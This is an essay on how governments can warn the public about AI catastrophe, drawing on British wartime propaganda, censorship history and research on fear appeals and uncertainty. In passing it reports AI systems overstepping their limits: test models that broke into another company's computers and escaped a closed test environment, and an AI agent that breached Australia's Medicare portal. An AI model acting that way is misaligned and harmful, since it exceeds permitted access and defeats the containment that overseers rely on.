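The most important steps in preventing an AI catastrophe are for companies to release only models they can control, for companies to stop people from using models to make weapons, and for states to avoid racing each other into carelessness. All three are essential, but citizens cannot bring about any of them by changing their habits. A campaign asking the public to be vigilant about AI would therefore be aimed at the wrong people. Under Home Intelligence's procedure, the government should regulate the companies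 and negotiate with the other states.

The four conditions for compulsion apply quite well to companies. A government would publish its reasons for regulating, including the test results it relies on. It would tell developers exactly what to do and by when, and make adjustments for cases such as university laboratories. Equal sacrifice may be the most important condition, because David Sacks has already suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic want regulation that would suit them. A law that burdened their smaller rivals more heavily, or exempted companies that supply the government, would seem to prove him right.

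A message to citizens might still win consent for regulation. Much of this consent seems to exist already in the United States, judging by responses to Quinnipiac's question on independent safety standards. A campaign to make supporters more worried would repeat the mistake of "Mightier Yet". They have heard much less about what a particular law would require and what it would cost them. Support may shrink once they learn this, but officials should want to find that out before the law passes.

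Messages could also encourage protective habits, although few habits would help much. Installing software updates promptly makes computers harder for people or AI agents to break into. Many people already do it, which puts it in Home Intelligence's middle grade of difficulty, alongside growing vegetables. But requiring manufacturers to install security updates automatically would protect more people than a poster could. An official who recommends such habits should admit that they reduce the damage from some attacks but do nothing to keep a powerful model under control.

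Reporting incidents is more promising, because a report is a single action, like giving blood. A member of the public who sees an AI agent do something dangerous could report it in a few minutes. But the best-placed witnesses work for AI companies and may risk their jobs by speaking. A legal duty on companies to report, with protection for employees who do so, would accomplish more than an appeal to conscience. Before asking for reports, the government would also need people in place to read and act on them, or the reports would pile up unused, as the wartime scrap did.

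Finally, a message might help people understand the issue better before they vote. This calls for explanation alone, because a government that tells voters how to feel about AI is campaigning for itself. It could publish what its own experts have found, where outside experts disagree, and what each proposed measure would do. The message would succeed if people could describe the disagreement afterwards. How worried they felt would be a poor measure, since a well-informed voter might be more worried or less.

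### Warning people before there is a law

Suppose a minister announces that AI could cause a catastrophe and asks everyone to take the danger seriously, but proposes no measure to reduce it. Many listeners would reason, as people did about gas masks, that if the danger were real the government would be doing something about it. They would be surer still if the government were also rushing through permits for new data centres. A government may have good reasons to permit data centres while fearing what companies might train in them, just as there may have been good reasons for the extra trains. Unless the minister gives those reasons, people will judge the danger by the government's actions rather than by the minister's warning.

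A serious objection to putting the law first is that it may not be possible. The wartime government had emergency powers and could impose many duties by order. Ministers today have to get a bill through a legislature, often against well-funded opposition, and legislators may not act until their voters ask them to. Voters are unlikely to ask for protection from a danger that nobody has explained to them. Oppenheimer's case for candour in 1953 rested on much the same point. If officials wait for a law before they explain the danger, the law may never pass.

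The reply is right about explanation, and Home Intelligence partly anticipated it by recommending explanation before a law as well as after. But it does not justify exhortation, because a public waiting for legislation may have to wait for years, and the factory workers of 1940 could not keep up an emergency pace for even one. The reply also assumes that the public is what holds legislators back. In 1939, the public was readier for food rationing than the politicians were. Something similar may be true of AI regulation in the United States, in which case officials should spend more of their effort persuading politicians.

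An official who must warn the public before there is a law can at least connect the warning to a decision. If ministers want outside experts to test frontier models, they can explain what the tests would look for, what the government cannot find out without them, and when the legislature is due to vote. If they have decided against a law, or other countries have refused to agree to one, ministers can explain why, as Home Intelligence advised.

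Home Intelligence recommended saying nothing when a campaign was merely desirable, and people lost very little by never seeing a poster about handkerchiefs. Silence about AI catastrophe is much harder to defend, because if a government knows of a grave danger and keeps quiet until it has a policy, people lose the chance to demand a better one.

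## Wording a warning

In April 1939, before the war had started, a group of British civil servants, academics, publicists and publishers began meeting over weekly lunches to write the country's first wartime posters. They expected heavy bombing to shatter people's nerves, and they wanted posters ready to put up when it did.

### The three posters of 1939

*The Planning, Design and Reception of British Home Front Propaganda Posters* (Lewis, 2004) lists what the planners wanted from the first slogan. It should be short, appeal to everyone, catch attention at once, steady people, incite them to action and fit ideas they already held. The planners also decided that it should stress an attitude of mind, because they assumed that people would already know what the war was about. A slogan meant for everyone, whatever happened, could hardly tell people to do anything specific.

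Budget limits pushed the planners further towards vagueness. They had proposed seven designs and a £112,000 campaign, according to *Keep Calm and Carry On* (2014), a post on the British government's history blog. The Treasury did not want to pay for any design that might prove too specific, and it blocked the plan on 26 June. The planners then asked for £45,000, enough for 2.5 million copies of a single design that they could vary. A.P. Waterfield, the civil servant responsible for planning the ministry, wanted to keep the design flexible, so the artist dropped pictures and used only words under a crown. The planners chose red and white because they believed the combination produced a psychological reaction, an idea they took from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*.

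By 6 July they had twenty versions. On 4 August the Home Secretary, Samuel Hoare, picked three:

- "Keep Calm and Carry On"
- "Your Courage, Your Cheerfulness, Your Resolution Will Bring Us Victory"
- "Freedom Is in Peril; Defend It with All Your Might"

"Keep Calm" made up 65% of the first print run, "Your Courage" 23% and "Freedom Is in Peril" 12%. In September the ministry put up "Your Courage" and "Freedom Is in Peril" across the country, in sizes from 15 by 10 inches to 20 by 10 feet.

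Hardly anyone saw "Keep Calm and Carry On" during the war, though many people now think of it as the slogan that sustained Britain through the Blitz. The ministry sent 2.45 million copies to local distribution centres, but held the posters back when the expected raids did not come. A 1939 progress report at The National Archives describes the poster as ready to go up "immediately following a severe air-raid". But paper was running short, and officials began to pulp the stock in April 1940, five months before the Blitz. The present craze began with a copy that turned up in a Northumberland bookshop in 2000, as The Conversation's *the terror behind Keep Calm And Carry On* recounts.

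Nobody knows what effect the "Keep Calm and Carry On" poster would have had during the war. Its later success on mugs and tea towels shows only that people enjoy the slogan in peacetime. Most Londoners were already calm in September 1940, and some might have taken offence at being told to keep calm.

### What readers made of them

Several officials had expected trouble. The Treasury official who approved the spending feared that people "might well resent having this poster crammed down their throats at every turn". Waterfield thought "Keep Calm" was "too commonplace to be inspiring", and that it might annoy people by seeming to doubt their nerves. At a planning meeting in May, somebody had objected that "freedom" was too academic an idea for the British.

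The most precise warning came in June from Rohan Butler, who was reviewing First World War posters for the planners. He noticed one that contrasted "you" with "we" and advised them to avoid that distinction carefully in future. Spencer-Bennett (2019), in *The Ministry of Information and the linguistic design*, found Butler's comment in the ministry's files. In July Waterfield, who had seen what was wrong with somebody else's slogan, suggested the one that would irritate people most, "Your Courage, Your Cheerfulness, Your Resolution will Bring us Victory".

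On 26 September the MOI asked Mass Observation to report on the effects of the red posters, especially why people were dissatisfied with them. Five days later the ministry said it could no longer use outside agencies. Mass Observation finished the study anyway, without pay or official authority, at a time when strangers who asked questions about government posters could easily be taken for spies.

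Mass Observation found that the pronouns in "Your Courage, Your Cheerfulness, Your Resolution Will Bring Us Victory" had divided the public from the government. Many people took "your" to mean civilians and "us" to mean the authorities, so the poster seemed to ask them to work for someone else's victory. Mass Observation compared it to a pub sign reading "Your purchase of beer will bring us profits". "Freedom Is in Peril" failed because none of its words had any popular appeal. George Orwell later agreed, calling the slogan futile and incapable of stirring strong feelings.

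The MOI's brief had invited complaints, and Mass Observation was hoping for more work. But Butler and the critic of "freedom" had identified the same two weaknesses before the posters went up, and neither was seeking a contract. The study is good evidence that the wording had the wrong effect on some readers, but not that it lowered anyone's morale.

The posters also called for courage before people needed it. Brigadier V.M.C. Napier wrote to *The Times* to ask whether it was wise to appeal to people's resolution when the war had made no appreciable demands on it. The *Daily Express* pointed out that recruiting offices were turning away men who were ready to fight, and ran the headline "Waste and Paste". In a later Mass Observation survey, "Your Courage" was the second most remembered government slogan, but nearly everyone who commented on it was disparaging, so measuring recall alone would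 have made it look like a success.

One of the posters' defenders was a Mr Beable, president of the London Poster Advertising Association. He wrote that the ministry had acted quickly, that simple words and strong colours suited the purpose, and that the journalists had certainly noticed the result. His members made their living from posters, but the newspapers that scorned them also had a motive, because they were quarrelling with the ministry over news and censorship. A year later, with bombs falling on London, *Advertiser's Weekly* remarked that the nation had finally reached the point of courage, cheerfulness and resolution. This suggests that the same slogan, with the same pronouns, might have annoyed people less in 1940.

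The ministry abandoned its commercial poster campaign after four weeks. Richard Crossman, who summarised Mass Observation's report for the ministry, concluded that it would have to test its publicity before and after issuing it. The following August, Mass Observation tested the word "crusade", which the ministry was considering building a campaign around. Observers asked people, including customers in an East End café, what the word meant to them. The ministry learned before printing anything that people were generally vague about it, though some thought of a mission or a strong fight and others of the Bible.

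### Fear and reassurance

The posters of 1939 told people how to feel without describing a danger or giving them anything definite to do. A fear appeal describes the danger and usually recommends an action. Psychologists have been testing such messages, mostly about health, since the 1950s and still disagree about the results.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest review. It combined experiments from 127 articles published between 1962 and 2014, with 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. On average, the more frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, which is a small effect. A randomly chosen person who had seen the more frightening message would score higher than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message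 made no difference.

Frightening messages worked better when they also told people that they could do something about the threat, and when they asked for a single action instead of a lasting change. One of the reviewers, Dolores Albarracín, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfired. She was more cautious in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015). The experiments had mostly compared more frightening content with less frightening content, rather than frightened people with calm ones. She advised against relying on fear alone and thought that teaching people the skills they needed would usually work better.

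Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) think fear appeals work only in "specific, rare circumstances". In their account, a person who feels threatened wants to be rid of the threat, and may take the recommended action if they believe they can. If they doubt it, they get rid of the feeling instead, for instance by deciding that the message is exaggerated.

This group's main complaint is about which experiments count. An earlier review by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, *Threatening communication*, accepted only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and then measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Six experiments are weak evidence that the successes are rare, but the strict standard is reasonable, because people often intend to do things that they never do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication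 Campaigns* covers 54 articles, most published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one of the studies measured behaviour. In that study, a frightening flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations than a flipchart without the fear appeal.

Both camps expect a frightening message to work best when people can do something effective about the threat. A smoker can stop smoking, but few citizens can do anything to prevent an AI catastrophe. If Kok and colleagues are right, many people will react defensively and dismiss the warning. If Tannenbaum and colleagues are right, the warning may make people a little more concerned without giving them anything obvious to do. Neither outcome would justify making an AI warning more frightening than the evidence requires.

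The experiments compare degrees of fear, so they don't support soothing messages like the "Keep Calm" poster. A plain description of a serious danger will frighten some people, but the research gives officials less reason to remove it than to add what can be done, and by whom.

### Experiments on AI warnings

Researchers have begun to test warnings about AI directly. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested critics' frequent argument that talk about extinction distracts people from harms AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or reproducing bias. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks,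 its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

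The title slightly overstates the results. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. After a correction for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third and largest experiment found no such effect, so chance is a good explanation for the earlier result. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, points out that talk of extinction might still divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention, even if individuals go on worrying about both kinds of harm. The experiments could not test this. An official can therefore mention catastrophe without much fear of making the public forget about fraud or bias, but should check whether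 work on those problems is losing funding, expertise or attention within government.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested longer texts. They questioned Americans before and after they read seven or eight pages about AI, and kept the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read one of two versions of a neutral explanation. One might say that nobody fully understands how AI models "think", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions, at least straight after reading.

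Another 97 of the participants read articles about catastrophic risks, with lines comparing AI to nuclear weapons and warning that the clock was ticking. Their opinion of AI's effect on society fell sharply. The researchers calculated that the answers were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had changed than if they had not. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing, for which the same ratio was about 37. It was unclear whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI, even though that fear is central to many such warnings.

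The loss of confidence in testing should worry a government that wants to offer testing as the remedy. A text that dwells on how dangerous and unpredictable AI is may persuade readers that no test could help. But the evidence for this loss is weaker than the ratio makes it look. Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after the reading, but they asked different questions about testing, and everyone got those in the same order, so some of the fall may have come from the change in questions.

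Campaigners have tested which subjects move people most. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages from a list of 18 and asked them to choose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last of the six themes, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health. The researchers infer that appeals about extinction cannot mobilise the public, partly because people defend themselves against reminders of death.

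Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Participants had to rank the messages, so one had to come last, and the ranking does not show whether that message had any effect by itself. Participants also did not have to sign a petition or write to a politician. The fieldwork took place in October 2025, and the surge of public attention after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will not engage with extinction. The finding is also less useful to a government than to a campaign, because a campaigner who wants AI regulation can choose to talk about jobs, while a minister who has evidence that AI agents might disable the water supply has to talk about that threat.

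The minister can choose where to begin. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to small groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and privacy, then describing the attack on Hugging Face, and only then future catastrophes. Small groups cannot show how a whole country would respond, and the aim was to win support for safety rules. But the order also makes sense for an honest explanation, because listeners hear what has already happened before they have to judge what might happen.

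Specific people also hold attention better than statistics. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia received one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories told through statistics. Nobody has yet been the victim of an AI catastrophe, so an official would have to invent a victim. Officials could instead describe a real incident involving a named company, though it would be less moving.

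Including an early date in a warning seems to have surprisingly little effect. Political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, the nearer dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly changed their support for measures such as retraining. The result may not apply to warnings about catastrophe rather than unemployment. But a minister who names an early date to create urgency may gain little from it, and will face the same difficulty as Sir John Anderson in 1940 if nothing happens by then.

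### Rewriting an official sentence

Official statements about AI catastrophe can be as vague as "Freedom Is in Peril". A House of Lords committee concluded that catastrophic risks were less likely than nearer ones such as cyber attacks, but could not be ruled out, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* paraphrases it. The committee gave some reasons, including a lack of early-warning signs. Without them, the conclusion comes down to a sentence like this:

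> Catastrophic risks from AI are less likely, but cannot be ruled out.

Nobody could prove it wrong, and few people could explain what it means. Suppose that the British government has put a bill on inspecting AI companies before Parliament. It could say this instead:

> In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing, with some safeguards switched off, had broken into another company's computers. Within a few years, more capable models could break into the computers that control power and water supplies, and their developers might be unable to stop them. Experts disagree about how likely this is, and nobody has a reliable figure. The government has asked Parliament to let independent inspectors check how AI companies contain their models, during testing as well as after release. MPs will vote in March.

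The original sentence says that risks exist but doesn't mention anyone involved. The new version names a company, its models, the developers who might lose control of them, and the people who will decide what to do. It uses "the government" where a speechwriter would probably put "we", because readers might think "we" includes the public, or might feel excluded by it, as readers did in 1939. The words about safeguards make the incident sound less alarming, but they should stay because an opponent would soon mention the safeguards if the government did not, and listeners would wonder what else it had left out.

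"Catastrophic risks" could mean a stock-market crash or the end of humanity. The new version describes one danger that people can picture and links it to something that has already happened. Because it is specific, it omits other dangers, including the deliberate misuse of AI. A longer statement would need to cover misuse separately, because putting both dangers in one sentence would make the warning vague again.

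"Less likely" only compares the danger with something else, and "cannot be ruled out" is true of both a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-ten chance. A reader who is already worried will assume something like one in ten, and a sceptic will assume something like one in a million. In the replacement, officials admit that there is no reliable figure, which at least gives both readers the same information. Some officials will fear that this admission will make people trust them less, and researchers have studied that question in other fields. But inventing a probability would be worse. "Within a few years" is deliberately vague because no agreed forecast would justify a date.

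The original also doesn't say what anyone is doing about the danger. Fear-appeal research suggests that this is the most damaging omission, although here Parliament would have to act rather than the reader. The measure also has to fit the threat. Promising to test models just before release would be reassuring but inadequate, because the models in the July incident escaped from a closed test environment before inspectors would have arrived.

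The new version is nearly ninety words long, compared with twelve for the original. It is too long for a poster, and journalists will shorten it, so officials should check that each sentence is still true when quoted alone. The second sentence is the most likely to be quoted, and it includes both "could" and "might".

A government should also test a warning on people who have never worked in government or AI, as Mass Observation tested the word "crusade" in a café. It should ask them what "contain" means, because an engineer will think of a model that cannot reach other computers, but someone else may picture a locked room. If several people do, the government can replace the word before a minister delivers the warning.

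## Releasing bad news and choosing who speaks

Careful wording does little good if people distrust the speaker or have already heard the news elsewhere. The MOI faced both problems in its second week.

### The night of 11 September 1939

British troops had been landing in France since 4 September 1939, and newspapers had instructions not to mention it. At midday on the 11th an official broadcast from Paris wrongly announced that the troops were attacking the Germans, and news agencies sent the claim round the world. According to the History of Government blog's *Chaos and Censorship in the Second World War* (2014), the Ministry of Information decided the secret had lost its value and asked the War Office to release the news. The War Office took until 9 pm to agree, and journalists in the ministry's press room heard at 9.40 pm.

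Many newspapers had morning editions to fill, so they submitted to the censors stories they had already drafted from the Paris broadcast, including its false claim. The war secretary, Leslie Hore-Belisha, feared that the censors would let something vital through, and he reimposed the ban at 11.30 pm. A senior Home Office official then had the police seize newspapers, block Fleet Street and stop newspaper trains. Meanwhile the French released more details. The War Office gave way and lifted the ban at 2.55 am, too late for some early editions.

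The Home Office ordered the police in, although Military History Matters attributes the decision to the MOI. The MOI had argued all night for release but still took the blame. The *Daily Express* first singled out Hore-Belisha for criticism, but a Commons debate two days later shifted the criticism to the MOI, which lost control of news and censorship on 9 October.

Both came back in May 1940, but the ministry still had no control over what was announced. Cyril Radcliffe, its director-general later in the war, explained the fault in the Ministry of Information's *News*. Each department decided what to announce, when, and in what words, and the ministry only passed the result to the press. He called it "a sort of official pump except that we lacked a handle".

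Press censorship worked better. Newspapers submitted stories voluntarily, and the censor's stamp protected them from prosecution. Radcliffe recalled in the Ministry of Information's *Censorship* that the government prosecuted newspapers no more than half a dozen times during the war. By the end of 1939 the censors had settled on stopping only facts that could help the enemy's military effort, not facts that were merely depressing or awkward for the government. But the armed services decided what counted as helping the enemy, and Radcliffe complained that an ounce of security seemed to outweigh "a ton of general public advantage".

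### Air raids without place names

When bombs began to fall on British towns in the summer of 1940, official bulletins gave little detail about where they had landed or what they had done, because a precise report could show the Germans whether their crews had found the target. But people passed on the details by telephone and letter. The Ministry of Information's *Daily Report on Morale* (1940) for 4 July noted many requests for either more detail or a better explanation of the secrecy. Two days later the Ministry reported a common remark: "Why don't they tell us? We can take it".

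Vague wording made things worse. The Ministry of Information reported on 10 July that people in the south-west who read that a raid had caused "a few" or "several" casualties concluded that the casualties were very heavy. People in bombed districts could not understand the phrase "damage was slight". The next day the Ministry warned that the suspicion had spread, and that people who knew of local deaths missing from the bulletins had begun to doubt all official news.

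The public did not demand to know everything. On 16 July the Ministry of Information reported that many people feared for evacuated children if bulletins named the places hit. Stephen Taylor of Home Intelligence thought the public respected "security reasons" when it could satisfy itself that they were valid. In his review for the Ministry, he also noted a delight in "knowing the worst" and a strange anxiety about not hearing it. When the government named Dover as the target of a raid on 29 July, three regions reported great satisfaction, and the Ministry found that Londoners hoped the government would name other targets when doing so would not help the enemy.

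The government did not keep this up. That autumn it named some bombed provincial towns and left others anonymous, including some that German radio had already named. After the raid on Coventry in November, Home Intelligence's observers found wildly exaggerated rumours about casualties. A lack of news made the rumours worse, as many radio sets were not working and few newspapers were getting through. The Ministry of Information's *Summary of Special Report on Coventry* (1940) recommended loudspeaker vans for the town and, for the rest of the country, an account as factual as security allowed. It also advised against overpraising the town's morale, because refugees would contradict it.

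Announcements implied that Coventry's industry had escaped serious damage and that Birmingham was almost normal the day after its own raid. By early December they had created "serious distrust of official news", and the Ministry of Information reported that more people were listening to German radio as a result. They had some reason to, because in May, according to the Ministry's *Public Opinion on the Present Crisis* (1940), the British had learned of the fall of Amiens and Arras from German broadcasts twelve hours before their own press and radio reported it.

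Nobody tested whether fuller news would have stopped the rumours. In June 1941 a Liverpool MP asked for casualty figures after each raid in order to stop them, but the government declined (Hansard, 1941). The reports are better evidence that people noticed gaps in the news and usually drew worse conclusions from them than officials intended.

### The sinking of the Lancastria

On 17 June 1940, the day France asked for an armistice, German aircraft sank the liner *Lancastria* off St Nazaire while it was evacuating British troops and civilian refugees. Churchill later put the dead at more than 3,000, and History Today's *The Sinking of the Lancastria* gives more than 3,500. Royal Museums Greenwich notes that the government never released an official figure.

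Churchill described his decision in a passage of his memoirs that the Press, a New Zealand newspaper, printed as *St. Nazaire Disaster* (1949). He forbade publication of the news of the sinking, saying that the newspapers had "quite enough disaster for to-day at least". He meant to release it within a few days, but so much else went wrong that he forgot. He wrote that the public did not learn of the sinking for some years, but the news came out after 37 days.

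| Date in 1940 | What the government did | What people outside it knew |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Churchill forbids publication | Survivors know |
| About 20 June | | The news is all over Liverpool, according to MPs |
| 24 June | The *Journal of Commerce* asks to print a paragraph; the MOI refuses | |
| 2 July | A weekly total of lost tonnage includes the ship without naming her | |
| Early July | | A rumour in Leeds puts the dead at 3,000 |
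| 24 July | The MOI lets British newspapers report the loss after the story appears abroad | A New York newspaper publishes it |
| 31 July and 1 August | Ministers defend the delay in Parliament | |

The Leeds rumour was close to Churchill's figure. Other versions were less accurate, and the *Daily Mail* complained in a leading article, preserved on Papers Past as *Silly Secrecy*, that the reported losses grew as the story spread. For five weeks the public could not tell the accurate rumours from the inaccurate ones.

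Home Intelligence reported on 26 July that the late announcement had damaged morale. People in Tunbridge Wells and Manchester feared that the government was holding back other bad news, and noticed that it had confirmed the loss only after an American newspaper printed it. One person said that the public had proved itself steady and "should not be treated as children", according to the Ministry of Information. On 29 July the ministry found that Londoners suspected shipping losses in general were extremely serious. The earlier silence had also made reassurances harder to believe. When the government announced two days later that another ship, the *Liverpool*, had not been lost, some people turned to the German broadcaster known as Lord Haw-Haw for what they thought would be a more accurate version, the ministry reported.

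Duff Cooper, the minister of information, gave the Commons two reasons for the delay. The German announcement had shown that the enemy did not know which ship they had sunk, and the government did not publish the loss of individual merchant ships. He also said he could not understand why anyone in Liverpool was bewildered (Hansard, 1940). These may have been real considerations, but Churchill remembered wanting to spare the public another disaster, which the censors' rules did not allow as grounds for stopping a story. The next day a government spokesman told the Lords that withholding the news "is not considered to have had a bad effect" on morale (Hansard, 1940), although the government's own researchers had reported the opposite six days earlier.

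The government seems to have lost some credibility through the delay, at a time when it might have needed people to believe an invasion warning. The report of 26 July opened by saying that morale was still high and people were cheerful, so the suppression did not weaken anyone's will to fight. Home Intelligence tended to overstate trouble, but it received complaints from several regions over nearly a week, and the *Daily Mail*, which had no access to the secret reports, thought that the delay had badly affected public opinion.

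Churchill's initial decision to withhold the news is easier to defend than the silence that followed. A delay of two or three days, while France was collapsing and the authorities traced relatives, would probably have caused little resentment. But nobody was responsible for ending it. If the order had expired on 20 June, somebody would have had to consider whether silence still served a purpose when much of Liverpool already knew.

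### Whom people believed

Taylor's review of October 1941 described how the public regarded the different wartime speakers. Listeners thought the BBC's honesty beyond question and put its mistakes down to "ineptitude rather than knavery". Newspapers influenced opinion on foreign affairs, where readers could not check the facts, but people were suspicious of "newspaper talk". They assumed that officials were inefficient. They admired the prime minister, partly because he never sounded gentle towards the enemy. They tended to blame disasters on someone in authority at home. When the news was bad, they blamed the press, the radio and, above all, the Ministry of Information.

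Taylor worked for the MOI and may have felt sorry for it, though the way it was treated in September 1939 supports his account. His praise of the BBC needs qualifying. Less than a year earlier, listeners had largely blamed the BBC for the misleading announcements about bombed towns, because they did not clearly distinguish between those who wrote official statements and those who read them out. The BBC's reputation suffered for errors made elsewhere, though it evidently recovered.

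Figures for trust in the news are scarce. Hodgson's *It Makes Me Spit* reports a Mass Observation survey of 200 people in April 1942, in which only 17% believed the news without reservation. Another 26% doubted the facts, and 18% thought they were not hearing everything. More than a third of *Daily Mirror* and *Daily Express* readers disbelieved the news, compared with 6% of *Times* readers and 9% of *Telegraph* readers. These newspaper figures rest on a few dozen readers at most, and the government had just threatened to close the *Mirror*, which probably lowered its readers' trust. But trust was also low in 131 interviews in a working-class part of London two years earlier, when only 24% believed the news.

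A speaker could win trust quickly and then lose some of it. In July 1940, listeners found Air Marshal Sir Philip Joubert, who broadcast about the air war, "friendly yet determined", and Home Intelligence noted growing confidence in his authority. By late November, according to the Ministry of Information, people were criticising both Joubert and Churchill for raising false hopes that Britain would soon defeat the night bomber. Joubert's expertise had made listeners more willing to believe the optimism, so they were more disappointed when the bombers kept coming.

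Churchill was a special problem for the censors because he was the most admired speaker in the country and also the hardest to coordinate with everyone else. He sometimes disclosed in speeches news that newspapers had orders not to print, according to Thomson (2011), a posthumous extract from the chief censor's recollections.

### What changed under Bracken

In June 1941, just before Brendan Bracken became minister, the War Cabinet settled the argument about news by leaving each department responsible for announcing its own affairs. Radcliffe had wanted either the power to correct bad announcements or freedom from responsibility for them, and in practice he got the second. The MOI stopped handling what it could not control and concentrated on distributing the news efficiently.

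Bracken made the arrangement work by getting on with journalists. He dealt mainly with proprietors and working reporters, and always denied having the power to tell them what to write. Time's *Leaflets & Lecturers* credited him with replacing senior staff and winning new respect from British newspapers. When a department wanted the press to keep quiet about something the censorship rules did not cover, the MOI could send editors a confidential letter explaining why. It rejected far more requests than it accepted because it thought editors would keep complying only if the letters were fair and infrequent.

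In July 1944 The Spectator (1944) dated the ministry's steady improvement from Bracken's arrival, but this was a journalist's verdict on a minister whom journalists liked. Hansard shows that a minister had already stated the policy of giving news "good or bad, as fully and as quickly as possible" in the Commons before Bracken took over. There is also little sign that the public believed the news more under him. The 17% who accepted it without reservation gave their answers nine months into his term. In July 1942, according to the Ministry of Information's *Official and Unofficial News* (1942), the ministry was still asking its regional officers how far people confused official and unofficial news. The War Cabinet's secrecy about the Bethnal Green inquiry came a year after that. Bracken repaired the ministry's relations with the press, which was a smaller achievement than making the government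 credible, though probably a necessary one.

### Admitting what nobody knows

Wartime officials mostly withheld facts they had. With AI they will often have to admit that they do not know.

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and Spiegelhalter tested whether such admissions make people trust the speaker less. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one with readers on the BBC News website. Participants read short news texts containing a figure on a topic such as unemployment, migration or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, while others saw it with a numerical range or a sentence saying the true figure might be somewhat higher or lower.

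People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. One likely reason is that a range such as "between 90 and 110" shows readers how wrong a figure could be, while "somewhat higher or lower" leaves them to guess. The people in 1940 who took "several" casualties to mean a great many were also guessing, although the officials who chose that word had a number and were hiding it.

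These experiments dealt with measured quantities, but nobody has measured the chance of an AI catastrophe, and the uncertainty about it comes largely from disagreement among experts. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that technical uncertainty, such as an error range, usually did no harm and sometimes helped, whereas news of expert disagreement tended to reduce people's trust or their belief in the claim. An official who cites van der Bles and colleagues to show that candour about AI does little harm is therefore claiming more than they found.

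There is also a political objection that opponents can exploit an honest "we don't know". The tobacco industry is the standard example. In 1969 an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product", and the industry spent decades exaggerating the uncertainties scientists had admitted. An investor who opposes AI regulation could do the same with a minister's statement that nobody has a reliable figure.

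Kreps and Kriner came closest to testing this in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (2020). In five survey experiments, more than 6,000 Americans read about forecasts of Covid-19 and, in some versions, about politicians' criticisms of them. Emphasising the uncertainty reduced trust in some contexts, which partly supports the objection. Playing it down raised support at first, but when the forecasts later changed, the gain shrank and trust in science could fall. In a smaller British experiment by Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), people read a confident or a cautious government announcement about Covid vaccines and then received information that conflicted with it. Willingness to have the vaccine fell more among those who had read the confident version.

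Candour may still persuade fewer people. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (2022), Kerr, Schneider and colleagues gave British participants either a persuasive text or a balanced one that set out risks, benefits and uncertainties. People who began neutral or hostile found the balanced text more trustworthy. But the persuasive text on nuclear power produced stronger support, even though its readers trusted it less. A government that expects to issue several warnings over several years has more reason than a campaigner to protect its credibility, even if that means persuading fewer people.

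Ministers have little room to claim certainty about AI, because the experts already disagree in public. A minister who claimed it would be contradicted, and opponents could use the claim more effectively than an admission of uncertainty. The minister can instead give a range where one exists and explain why where it does not. After an incident, for example, investigators may be able to say that an AI agent accessed between 2,000 and 5,000 records. On the likelihood of a catastrophe, the minister can say what the experts disagree about, such as whether developers will learn to control models before the models become much more capable. Presenting the spread of opinions in an expert survey as a range would be a mistake, because it is not a margin of error and the true answer may lie outside it.

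### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

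The delay was longer than the one over the *Lancastria*, and this time the government did not have the news, whereas in 1940 it had kept the news from the public. If a journalist had asked in July 2026 whether an AI agent had ever broken into a Medicare system, a minister could have said no in good faith, and the denial would have looked like a lie by September. Radcliffe could at least seek news from the Admiralty and the War Office, which belonged to the same government as the MOI, but a minister cannot release a fact that only a foreign company holds.

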